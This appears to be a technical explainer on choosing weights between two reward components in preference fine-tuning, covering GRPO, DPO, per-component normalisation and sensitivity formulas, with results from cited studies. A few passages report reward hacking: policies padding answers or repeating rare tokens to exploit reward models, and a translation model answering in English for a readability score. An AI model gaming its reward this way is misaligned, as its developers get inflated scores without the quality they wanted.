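# Choosing the weight between two reward components in preference-based fine-tuning

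## What are the two reward components, and where does their weight enter training?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. Developers take a model that can already write fluent text and follow instructions, and adjust it towards responses that people (or AI judges standing in for people) prefer. Each response receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model to produce responses with higher rewards.

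A single measure often doesn't cover everything developers want from a model. A chat assistant should help its users but decline some requests, and a mathematics model should reach the right answer, preferably concisely. Developers therefore compute two rewards for each response, called components and written r1 and r2, and combine them into one. The weight sets how much each component counts.

The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of that model from before the training stage began.

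### From comparisons to an updated policy

The standard recipe, as Lambert sets it out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), starts with comparisons. Annotators read one prompt with two responses and pick the better response. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, s, for a prompt and response together. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices:

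P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The formula gives A a 50% chance of being the annotator's choice when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. Fitting the model means adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The loss on each pair is minus the logarithm of that probability. Only the gap between the scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

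Once the reward model is available, training repeats three steps. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then generates the next batch of responses.

Unchecked, this loop can carry the policy a long way from sensible text. Lambert lists repeated passages, sudden switches of language and runs of special characters among the results. Most recipes that use a learned reward model therefore subtract a KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The quantity to maximise becomes:

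average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, so the reward moves it less. The training code estimates the divergence by taking each sampled response's log-probability under the policy and subtracting its log-probability under the reference model.

The weight enters at the scoring step, which combines the two scores into a single reward. Later steps use only this combined reward, so the weight is tied to β. For example, doubling both components changes the balance of the objective exactly as halving β would.

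Most updates use a response's advantage in place of its raw reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the advantage as the return from an action minus the average return the policy gets from the same position. Older methods train a second network to predict that average. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and correctness earns 1 point. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

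GRPO became popular for tasks where a program can check the answer, so no reward model is necessary. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, has a reasoning stage of this kind, where the reward is 1 if the final answer matches a stored one and 0 otherwise. The KL coefficient in that stage is zero. Lambert reports that many reasoning recipes now switch off the KL penalty, which leaves any second reward component to do more to restrain the policy. A rule check and a learned preference score can fail in quite different ways, so a finding about weights in one setting may not apply to the other.

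The best-known direct preference method, Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on comparisons with no separate reward model or sampling loop. It uses the fact that the KL-penalised objective above has an exact best policy for any given reward, so the equation for that policy can be rearranged to give the reward a policy implies. This implied reward is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, plus a term that cancels whenever two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy to the comparisons. Switching to a direct method does not remove the need for a weight. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) presents a method without reward models that still takes one weight for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. Given a request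 for a sexually explicit scene, the model trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused in one line, while the model trained at 0.5 refused and offered to help with a romantic scene.

### Two ways to write the combined reward

Developers write the sum either as a weighted average or as a main reward with an addition:

w·r1 + (1−w)·r2, with w between 0 and 1

r1 + ν·r2, with ν zero or above

Suppose a user has locked their keys in the car and asks how to get in. Response A explains how to open the door with a wedge and a rod. Response B recommends roadside assistance and lists the proof of ownership the technician will want. Let r1 be the score for helpfulness and r2 the score for harmlessness. We use invented scores: A has r1 = 0.9 and r2 = 0.2, and B has r1 = 0.5 and r2 = 0.8. The weighted average for each response is as follows.

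| w (weight on helpfulness) | Total for A | Total for B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.71 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.62 | tie |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.59 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.53 | A |

A scores 0.4 higher on helpfulness, and B scores 0.6 higher on harmlessness. The order flips when w equals B's lead divided by the sum of the two leads, which is 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.6. If one response had scored higher on both components, no value of w strictly between 0 and 1 could have changed the order.

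If a GRPO group contained only these two responses, their advantages would be +1 and −1 on either side of the tipping point, however small the gap between their rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation scales any difference to the same size. Moving w from 0.59 to 0.61 would therefore reverse the update for this prompt. Real groups are larger, which makes the change less abrupt.

The two forms are related by ν = (1−w)/w, so w = 0.5 corresponds to ν = 1 and w = 0.6 to ν = 2/3. With corresponding weights, both forms rank every pair of responses identically, but the size of the reward differs. Moving from w = 0.5 to ν = 1 doubles the reward, so a developer using a KL penalty would also have to double β to keep the same balance between reward and penalty. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling, so β can stay the same. In either form, equally weighted components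 may not have equal influence, because their scores may differ widely in spread.

### Which signals developers pair

The classic pair is helpfulness and harmlessness, and both scores usually come from learned models. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) uses the weighted average, with one reward model for each quality and a range of values for w. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses the additive form R − ν·C, with a fixed weight, as a baseline for its own method. R is the helpfulness score, and C is a "cost" that rises with harmfulness, so it is subtracted.

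A second common arrangement combines an overall quality score with a rule check. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), the reward is (1−λ) times an outcome score plus λ times a format score, plus a term for the quality of the reasoning. The format score encourages structured output and doesn't measure whether people would like the answer.

Reasoning models are now commonly trained on correctness and length together. Length is included because reward-driven training tends to make responses longer. On one test in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO against a learned reward model raised a policy's score from 66.6 to 85.8 while its answers grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The obvious remedy is to penalize length. *Rufus-Air* compares the length of each response with that of the shortest correct one in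 its group and applies a penalty that grows with the excess, up to a cap.

The weight in such pairs often has no symbol of its own. *Read Before You Use* (2026) adds a length penalty to a correctness score between 0 and 1, given by an AI judge that has the right answer. The penalty is zero up to twice the length of the right answer, then grows linearly to −0.5 at four times its length. If the right answer has 10 words, a 30-word response loses 0.25 and a 40-word response loses 0.5. The 0.5 acts as the weight, since it makes a perfect 40-word answer earn the same reward as a half-right 20-word one.

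A length penalty can reduce accuracy more than developers expect. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), training on a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer contains, brought test accuracy to 24.6%. Adding a penalty on reasoning beyond 8,000 tokens made the reasoning much shorter, but accuracy reached only 20.91%, probably because some of the tasks needed the extra steps.

### Why not collect one overall judgement?

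Developers could avoid setting a weight by asking annotators which response is better overall, but each annotator would then apply a private weight. Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict with the question of how to become a serial killer: a full, well-organised answer is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless, so "better" has no settled meaning. Their annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately, and modestly less often, 61.65%, when asked for a single overall preference. In their own spot checks, the researchers also approved more of the separate labels (at least 90%) than of the overall ones (under 80%).

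A single reward model trained on both sets of comparisons may also learn one quality badly, even when the labels for each are clean. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on helpful comparisons, harmless comparisons or both. On ordinary chat comparisons from an easy test set, the mixed models did as well as the helpful-only ones, at 88% against 87%. But on one set of pairs with a superficially attractive wrong answer, the mixed models lost the advantage of harmlessness training. They chose correctly 21% of the time, compared with 74% for the harmless-only models and 23% for the helpful-only models. These were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so the result is a reason for caution about mixed reward models, but it doesn't show how the large ones that companies use would perform.

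Keeping the two reward models separate also lets a developer change the weight and retrain without collecting new comparisons. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues for keeping the criteria separate until the system is used. A policy trained at one weight under a weak KL penalty concentrates on the responses that are best at that weight. When judged at another weight with different best responses, it performs worse than a system that keeps the criteria separate and selects among candidate responses at the time of use.

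### Two questions in one number

The reward scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for qualities that nobody can measure directly. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking what you care about once you optimize the proxy. Past some point, the score can keep rising while true quality falls. Lambert gives examples from fine-tuning in which policies learned to write long, confident answers that scored well without helping anyone, and to repeat rare tokens that raised the score through a quirk of the reward model.

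Choosing the weight therefore requires both a value judgment about how much harmlessness a given amount of helpfulness is worth and an assessment of how far each score can be trusted as a measurement. Someone could be sure of the value judgment and still pick a bad weight because one of the scores is easier to exploit than they supposed.

In the locked-car example, suppose the developer has thought about the trade-off and wants w = 0.7. On the scores above, training favours A. But if the helpfulness model overrates long answers and A's true helpfulness is 0.7, not 0.9, then the true totals at the same w are 0.55 for A and 0.59 for B. Training has then pushed the policy towards the response that is worse by the developer's own standard. Lowering w below 0.6 would make training favour B on this prompt, but it would also shift the trade-off on every other prompt, including those where the helpfulness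 score was accurate.

Such errors are fairly common. In Dai and colleagues' first training round, the helpfulness model's rankings matched the annotators' on 78.13% of test pairs, and the harmlessness model's matched on 74.47%. A rule check is far more reliable at measuring its target, but that target may be as narrow as a word count.

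## Why do equal weights rarely give equal influence?

Equal weights can give two scores very unequal influence, even if both scores are perfectly accurate. A weight multiplies a score, so the score's influence also depends on how much it varies between responses. If helpfulness scores range over ten points and harmlessness scores over half a point, harmlessness will rarely decide which response has the higher total.

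### What sets the spread of a score

The designer of a rule check picks its scale. In one tool-calling task, where the policy writes requests to outside programs, the correctness score runs from −3 to 3 and the format score is 0 or 1. These ranges are conventions, and they don't mean that correctness matters six times as much as format.

With a learned reward model, the scale comes from the annotators. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a score gap into a probability, and solving it for the gap gives:

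s(A) − s(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of annotators who prefer A. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a cleanly written answer to a garbled one, but only 60% prefer an answer with a safe drug dose to one with a dangerous dose, because many of them miss the error. The reward gap is 2.9 points for the first pair and 0.4 for the second. Both gaps correctly reflect how often annotators agreed, but they don't measure which fault does more harm.

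If annotators agree on every pair of some kind, the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, however wide it gets, so the final gap depends partly on when the developer stops training. The spread of scores also depends on the policy. If a policy refuses nearly every dangerous request, its responses get similar harmlessness scores, even if the reward model could distinguish a much wider range.

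According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), only the rank order of a reward model's scores is trustworthy, because the model learned from pairwise choices. A gap of 0.6 points might reflect a real difference in quality between some responses but not between others. One method in the guide, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, therefore uses only each response's rank within its group, not its score.

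### From spread to effective weight

Suppose two reward components, r1 and r2, have uncorrelated scores with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. The variances of uncorrelated scores add, so under equal weights the combined variance is proportional to 3² + 0.5² = 9.25, and r1 accounts for 97% of it.

If both scores follow a bell curve, the combined reward ranks a random pair of responses in the same order as r1 about 95% of the time and in the same order as r2 about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. To give the two components equal influence, the developer would have to set w, the weight on r1, to 1/7, leaving 6/7 for r2.

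Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived a formula that makes this idea of effective weight precise. It gives the correlation between a component and the advantage that GRPO computes from the sum, assuming a very large group. For r2, with the weights already multiplied in, the formula is:

correlation of r2 with the advantage = (variance of r2 + covariance of r1 and r2) / (standard deviation of r2 × standard deviation of the sum)

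The covariance is the correlation between the two components multiplied by both standard deviations. The table applies the formula to the example above.

| Correlation between r1 and r2 | r1 with the advantage | r2 with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.99 | −0.36 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Most of r2's apparent gain in influence in the last row comes from its correlation with r1. The first row is more worrying because, although r2 has a positive weight, responses that score well on it tend to get negative advantages, so training pushes r2 down. With these spreads, that happens whenever the correlation is below −1/6. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on many risky requests, so a modest negative correlation between them is plausible.

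Ichihara and colleagues saw the reward component with the smaller spread decline during training. They trained three small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using a reward that added a learned measure of translation accuracy to an automatic readability score. Readability had the larger standard deviation throughout the training curves they plotted. GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. The model based on Llama went from 0.67 to 0.90 on readability and from 0.65 to 0.60 on accuracy. In one example, it answered in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

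### A weight hidden in the preference data

A developer who trains one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons has no weight w to set. The mix of comparisons determines the trade-off instead.

Suppose annotators judging helpfulness prefer a detailed answer to a risky request, while those judging harmlessness prefer a refusal. If three quarters of these comparisons are about helpfulness, the loss is lowest when the model gives the answer a 75% chance of winning, which requires scoring it ln 3, or about 1.1 points, above the refusal. With equal numbers of each comparison, the two responses get the same score, and with the proportions reversed, the refusal scores 1.1 points higher. A team that collects more harmlessness comparisons just to cover more topics may therefore also shift the trade-off.

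The exact weight depends on how hard the comparisons are as well as how many there are. Each pair influences training in proportion to how badly the model currently predicts it. A pair the model already gets right with 95% confidence has a tenth as much influence as one at 50%, so a large set of easy comparisons can have less influence than a small set of hard ones. The mixed reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained contain a weight of this kind, which a developer can change only by refitting the reward model.

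### Normalising after the components are summed

GRPO adds the weighted components, then computes the advantages from the totals. Dividing by the standard deviation standardizes the overall size of the advantages but leaves the balance between components unchanged, because it divides every response's total by the same number. In the example above, r1 still accounts for 97% of the variance.

Subtracting the mean also removes a component's influence on the update for any prompt where all the sampled responses score the same on it. If every response follows the required format, for example, each earns the same format point, the mean rises by one point, and the subtraction cancels it. A component's effective weight over a batch therefore depends on how many prompts have responses that differ on it, and that number changes as the policy learns.

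A reward component's influence can change greatly during training. *PAPO* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a single rule-checked reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The share of responses with zero advantage, because all the responses in their group were correct or all were incorrect, rose from about 40% to 69%. If the reward had included a second component, that component alone would have determined the update for those groups.

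When all responses in a group get the same score on the main task, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight on the second component. Suppose two responses both score 0 on the main task and score 0.4 and 0.6 on a second component with a weight of 0.01. Their totals are 0.004 and 0.006. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as with a weight of 1.

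*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) traces a training collapse to this division. Agents were trained on long tasks that they rarely completed, with an extra reward for accurate predictions. When every attempt in a group failed, only the prediction reward differed between attempts, and the division magnified those differences. The agents settled into situations that were easy to predict. Leaving out the division was enough to make the damage benign instead of catastrophic.

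Effective weights also drift when training goes well. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with equal weights on the tool-calling task, where both scores come from rule checks. The correctness score rose quickly and levelled off around step 25 to 30. The format score stayed near zero during that rise and improved mainly afterwards. After correctness levelled off, its scores hardly varied within a batch, so most of the remaining variation came from format. Influence had therefore shifted from correctness to format, although the weights had not changed.

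### Normalising each component first

Another option is to normalise before adding. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, call their version Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It has three steps:

1. For each component separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
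3. Normalise the sums across the whole batch, so that adding more components doesn't make the advantages larger.

In the example with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, each component now contributes half the variance. Multiplying a component by ten or adding five to it changes nothing, so the arbitrary scale of a reward model no longer matters.

Liu and colleagues motivate the method with a small example. A prompt has two responses, and each response faces two pass-or-fail checks worth one point each. In one group, the first response passes neither check and the second passes one. In another group, the second response passes both. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups, so passing two checks earns no more than passing one. GDPO gives −1 and +1 in the first group and −2 and +2 in the second, before the batch step. (Liu and colleagues print 0.71 and 1.41 because they use the version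 of the standard deviation that divides by n − 1, which is 1 here, instead of n.)

They tested the idea mainly on tool calling. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on about 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt and equal reward weights, then measured accuracy and format compliance on a public function-calling benchmark. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Results for the trained models are averages over five runs.

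| Policy | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | none | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters | none | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO is modest, especially for the larger model. The 0% is more striking. It is an average over five runs, so every run must have ended with no format compliance. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the division can make training unstable. The difference in scale may also have contributed, because without the division correctness rewards can differ by up to 6 points and format rewards by at most 1. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

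This result is the opposite of the one in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, where removing the division helped. The two are compatible because the division magnifies whatever still varies within a group. For the agents, that was a distraction, while for the tool-calling models it was probably the format score, which they still had to learn.

Other teams have also found gains from separate normalisation, though not every time. Ichihara and colleagues used the first two steps in 2025. In their translation experiment, an AI judge preferred the trained Llama-based model's translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time with separate normalisation and 35.6% of the time with GRPO. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) applied separate normalisation to image classification, with rule checks for format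 and accuracy, and gained 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points over GRPO.

He et al. repeated the tool-calling comparison on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.82% against 32.55%) but lower with the 3-billion-parameter model (35.58% against 36.27%).

The difference was much larger in mathematics. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with rule-based rewards for correctness and length. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 42.6% with GDPO and 33.2% with GRPO. The model had scored 47.8% before this training, so both methods reduced accuracy while shortening the answers. The average length fell from 2,212 tokens to 487 with GDPO and 834 with GRPO.

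Two components with equal spread can still differ in how easy they are to learn. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with a length limit, it reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps under either method, while correctness dropped at first. They therefore tried smaller length weights and a length reward that only correct answers could earn.

### The cost of separate normalisation

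Dividing each component by its own standard deviation gives rare events a large effect. Suppose we run a format check on 16 responses. If 8 pass and 8 fail, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each failure gets an advantage of −1. If 15 pass and 1 fails, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the failure gets about −3.9 and each pass gets about +0.26.

Suppose that 8 of the 16 responses have the right answer, including the one with the format failure. Under GDPO with equal weights, that response gets +1 for correctness and −3.9 for format, or −2.9 in total. A wrong answer in the right format gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74. Training therefore pushes down that correct answer nearly four times as hard as each wrong one. GRPO would give both kinds of response about −0.88, since each passed one check.

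Whether this is a fault depends on the component. If the component checks for dangerous instructions, a developer may well want one failure in 16 to count heavily. That much influence seems out of proportion for a misplaced tag, particularly once the policy almost always gets the format right.

Normalising each component separately can also amplify noise in continuous scores. He and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which one component has nearly converged and varies only by random fluctuations of ±0.05. Separate normalisation stretches these to ±1.41. A real difference on the other component has a normalised value of 1.73, and the added noise is enough to swap the order of two responses. GRPO ranks them correctly in this example because the noise stays small in the sum. Wang and colleagues similarly object that, under GDPO, a component close to its maximum keeps its full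 influence in any group where it still varies, even though little is left to gain.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes GDPO's normalisation as a form of implicit reward weighting. This seems right, since dividing by the standard deviation is the same as multiplying by a weight that varies by prompt. GDPO replaces weights that depend on arbitrary scales with weights that depend on how rare a difference is. Components that score the same for every response in a group still have no influence there, so the effective weights over a batch keep changing.

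### Correcting for correlated components

Normalising each reward component separately equalises their spreads but doesn't remove the correlations between them. If two of three components measure nearly the same quality, that quality counts almost twice. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a step called whitening, which converts the normalised components into uncorrelated ones before summing them.

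The evidence for whitening is mixed so far. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) compared it with GDPO on tool calling. With three or four correlated rewards, whitening reached a higher training reward in every run, but its accuracy on held-out problems was no higher, and was about 0.03 lower with four rewards. With two rewards, GDPO did better. When those two rewards were nearly identical, whitening lowered the one with the smaller weight. This can happen because whitening magnifies the small difference between near-duplicate rewards, and if one has a larger weight, the magnified difference can act as a penalty on the other.

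Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, changed only the number that GRPO divides by. GRPO uses the standard deviation of the summed reward, which depends on the components' scales as well as their correlations. In one of their examples, two of three components have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but the third has such a large scale that its variance makes up 91% of the total. CorrGRPO removes the scales from the divisor. For two components that both vary within the group, the formula is:

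advantage = (r1 + r2 − group mean of the sum) / √(2 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between r1 and r2 within the group, and r1 and r2 already include their weights. The divisor is 1.41 when the components are uncorrelated and 2 when they are perfectly correlated. If r2 is an exact copy of r1, the sum is twice r1 and the divisor is 2, so the copy adds nothing.

CorrGRPO changes how strongly each prompt counts relative to the others, but it does not balance the components within a group. The numerator is the same sum as in GRPO, so a component with 97% of the variance keeps its 97%. When only one component varies, the divisor is 1 and the differences keep their original size, so a small weight still has a small effect in groups where GRPO would override it. In the earlier case, where both responses failed the main task and the second component had a weight of 0.01, the advantages would be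 −0.001 and +0.001 instead of −1 and +1.

Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO with rule-checked rewards in three areas. For programming, they combined seven components, including whether the code ran, whether it passed every test and how fast it was. Averaged over four benchmarks, the largest model passed 51.49% of problems with CorrGRPO, 48.88% with GDPO and 47.28% with GRPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average for the three smaller models, beating GRPO by 0.80 to 2.27 points.

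On tool calling, it raised the share of fully correct calls from 63.38% to 67.61% for one model. The test split had only 80 examples, so the gain is about three more correct answers. Results on a separate benchmark also improved by 1.14 to 3.94 points across three models.

The third area was agent security, where a policy had to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions planted in the material it read. The two reward components had equal weights. On a combined measure of usefulness and security, CorrGRPO raised the smallest model's score from 60.13% to 89.62%, but the largest model's score fell slightly, from 80.26% to 79.62%.

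When Hu and colleagues also tried the new divisor in GDPO's final batch step, the average on the programming benchmarks fell slightly, from 48.88% to 48.21%. GDPO has already put the components on a similar scale by that step, so there is little left to correct.

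## How much does behaviour change when the weight changes?

With a KL penalty, there is an exact answer to how much an ideal policy changes when a developer moves w from 0.5 to 0.6. An ideal policy can take any probability distribution over responses, and training has optimised it perfectly. Real training falls short of this ideal, and experiments give some idea of how far.

### The ideal policy

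For a single prompt, training maximises the average combined reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the short derivation of the best policy. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain. This requires every response to have the same value of

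R − β · ln(policy probability / reference probability)

where R is the response's combined reward. Rearranging gives the policy:

policy probability = reference probability × exp(R/β) / Z

This exponentially tilted policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z cancels when you compare two responses, so training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((R(A) − R(B))/β).

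In the locked-car example, response A explains how to open the door and response B recommends roadside assistance. At w = 0.7, A's total is 0.10 higher than B's. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e, or about 2.7. At w = 0.5, A's total is 0.10 lower, so training divides the odds by 2.7. With β = 1, the odds change by a factor of only 1.1 at either weight.

### The sensitivity formula

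Raising w slightly adds r1 − r2, times the size of the increase, to each response's combined reward. Responses with an above-average r1 − r2 become more probable, and the others become less probable. In the ideal policy, each response's log-probability changes by its r1 − r2, minus the average r1 − r2, divided by β. Multiplying this by r1 and averaging over responses gives:

change in average r1 per unit of w = Cov(r1, r1 − r2) / β

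Cov is the covariance across the policy's own responses to one prompt, at the current w. For a whole set of prompts, average the result over them. The covariance equals the variance of r1 minus the covariance of r1 and r2, so three things determine the sensitivity:

- **The variance of r1.** If all the policy's responses to a prompt score about the same on r1, reweighting has little to work with.
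- **The covariance of r1 and r2.** If responses that do well on one component tend to do badly on the other, a change in w moves r1 further. If the two rise together, it moves r1 less.
- **β.** Halving β doubles the sensitivity, as long as the covariance stays the same.

Raising the weight on r1 can lower r1. Suppose r1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, r2 has a standard deviation of 3, and their correlation is 0.5. The variance of r1 is then 0.25 and the covariance is 0.75, so the sensitivity of r1 to w is −0.5/β. It is negative because most of the upward pressure on r1 came from r2, and raising w reduces the weight on r2.

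The formula also works for qualities that neither component measures. For example, replacing the first r1 with response length gives the change in average length per unit of w.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives two responses to a prompt with equal probability. One scores (1, 0), meaning 1 on r1 and 0 on r2, and the other scores (0, 1). Their combined rewards are w and 1 − w, which differ by 2w − 1. The ideal policy gives the first response with probability

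1 / (1 + e^(−(2w − 1)/β))

| w | Chance of the (1, 0) response at β = 1 | Chance at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 98% |

Moving w from 0.4 to 0.6 changes behaviour slightly at β = 1 and nearly reverses it at β = 0.1. For these scores, the chance rises from 12% to 88% as w goes from 0.5 − β to 0.5 + β. At β = 0.005, a value used in one of the experiments below, that change takes only a move in w from 0.495 to 0.505.

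The sensitivity formula gives the slope at a single point, so it is reliable only for small changes in w. At w = 0.5 the covariance is 0.5, so at β = 0.1 the slope is 5. That slope implies that a change of 0.2 in w would raise the chance by 100 percentage points. The actual rise is 76 points, because the covariance drops to 0.21 as the policy settles on one response.

The effect of changing w also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gives the (1, 0) response only 1% of the time, the two responses become equally likely at w = 0.73 when β = 0.1. When β = 1, even w = 1 raises the probability of the (1, 0) response to only 2.7%.

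A real policy answers many prompts, each with its own tipping point. If the tipping points are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, average behaviour changes gradually over that range, even if the response to each prompt changes abruptly. If many prompts share a tipping point, a small change in w can alter much of the policy's behaviour.

### Why raising ν does two things

At ν = 1 the additive form gives twice the reward of the weighted average, as noted earlier. In general, the factor is 1 + ν:

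r1 + ν·r2 = (1 + ν) · (w·r1 + (1 − w)·r2), with w = 1/(1 + ν)

The additive form with a KL coefficient of β is therefore the same as the weighted average with a KL coefficient of β/(1 + ν). Raising ν from 1 to 3 lowers w from 0.5 to 0.25 and also halves the KL penalty relative to the reward.

This second effect is easiest to see on a prompt where the components agree. Suppose one response scores (1, 1) and another scores (0, 0), the reference model gives them equally often, and β = 1. Under the weighted average, the better response has a 73% chance at every w. Under the additive form, its chance depends on ν:

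| ν | Chance of the better response | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.60 |

Raising ν changes the policy on this prompt even though there is no trade-off. So if an experiment raises ν with β fixed, we can't tell whether a result came from the new balance or from the larger distance to the reference model. For example, if ν is the weight on safety, a loss of fluency at high ν could come from the distance alone. Multiplying β by 1 + ν removes this confound.

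The weighted average has a milder version of the problem. If the components are uncorrelated and have equal spread, the standard deviation of the combined reward is 29% lower at w = 0.5 than at w = 0 or 1. With a correlation of −0.5, it is 50% lower. As a result, the policy tends to stay closer to the reference model at middle weights. It is safer to compare policies at the same KL divergence, or at least to report the divergence for each weight.

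### How well the formula predicts real training

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a general version of the sensitivity formula, which predicts that for any change to the reward, a feature of the responses will change in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward. Changing w is a special case, in which the reward changes by the step in w times r1 − r2. The researchers retrained a learned reward model to give more or less reward for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, but they didn't vary a weight between two components.

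The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy from six starting points with each of nine reward models, for 54 runs of 200 steps. Before each run, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, scored them and fixed their forecasts of how the responses would change. They set aside two reward models because many responses under them grew to the length limit. Under the other seven, the forecast had the same sign at every starting point for 20 changes, and it gave the right direction for all 20. It also explained 82% of the variation in how much headings, list markers and length changed, with one fitted coefficient for each. Including the two excluded models raised this to 83%.

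A simpler forecast, based only on the features whose reward the researchers had deliberately changed, explained 50% of the change in behaviour. It did worst on length, where it explained 7% of the change, compared with 84% for the covariance forecast. A developer who changes a weight should therefore expect side effects on qualities that neither component explicitly scores.

After 200 steps, the policy had responded to the change in weight about a quarter as much as the ideal policy would. At β = 0.005, the ideal formula multiplies the covariance by 1/β, or 200, but the fitted multipliers were between 41 and 49.

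Wang and colleagues also varied β in separate runs of 400 steps. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0025 should have quadrupled the eventual change in formatting, but it grew only 1.9-fold. The speed of the early change hardly depended on β, which makes sense because the penalty has little effect until the policy has moved away from the reference model. The researchers conjecture that training has a hidden pull towards its starting point, perhaps from clipping or finite step sizes, equivalent to adding about 0.0065 to β. A later test found a smaller pull, equivalent to adding 0.0029, after an increase in reward and none after a cut.

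In the main runs too, lowering a weight had a different effect from raising it. By step 200, cutting the reward for headings had reduced headings two to three times as much as forecast. The effects of lowering and raising a weight may therefore not be equal and opposite, particularly if the policy already produces a lot of what the component rewards.

The scale problem from the previous subsection also came up in these runs. Most of them used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that subtracts a mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a reward model with more widely spread scores causes larger updates. The spread differed between reward models by a factor of up to 1.56. When the researchers repeated some runs with the spreads equalised at the start, the covariance forecast explained 66% of the changes by the end. In another batch, trained with GRPO, a forecast adjusted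 for GRPO's division by the standard deviation explained 75%. All this evidence comes from one small policy and one family of reward models, so the exact figures may not carry over.

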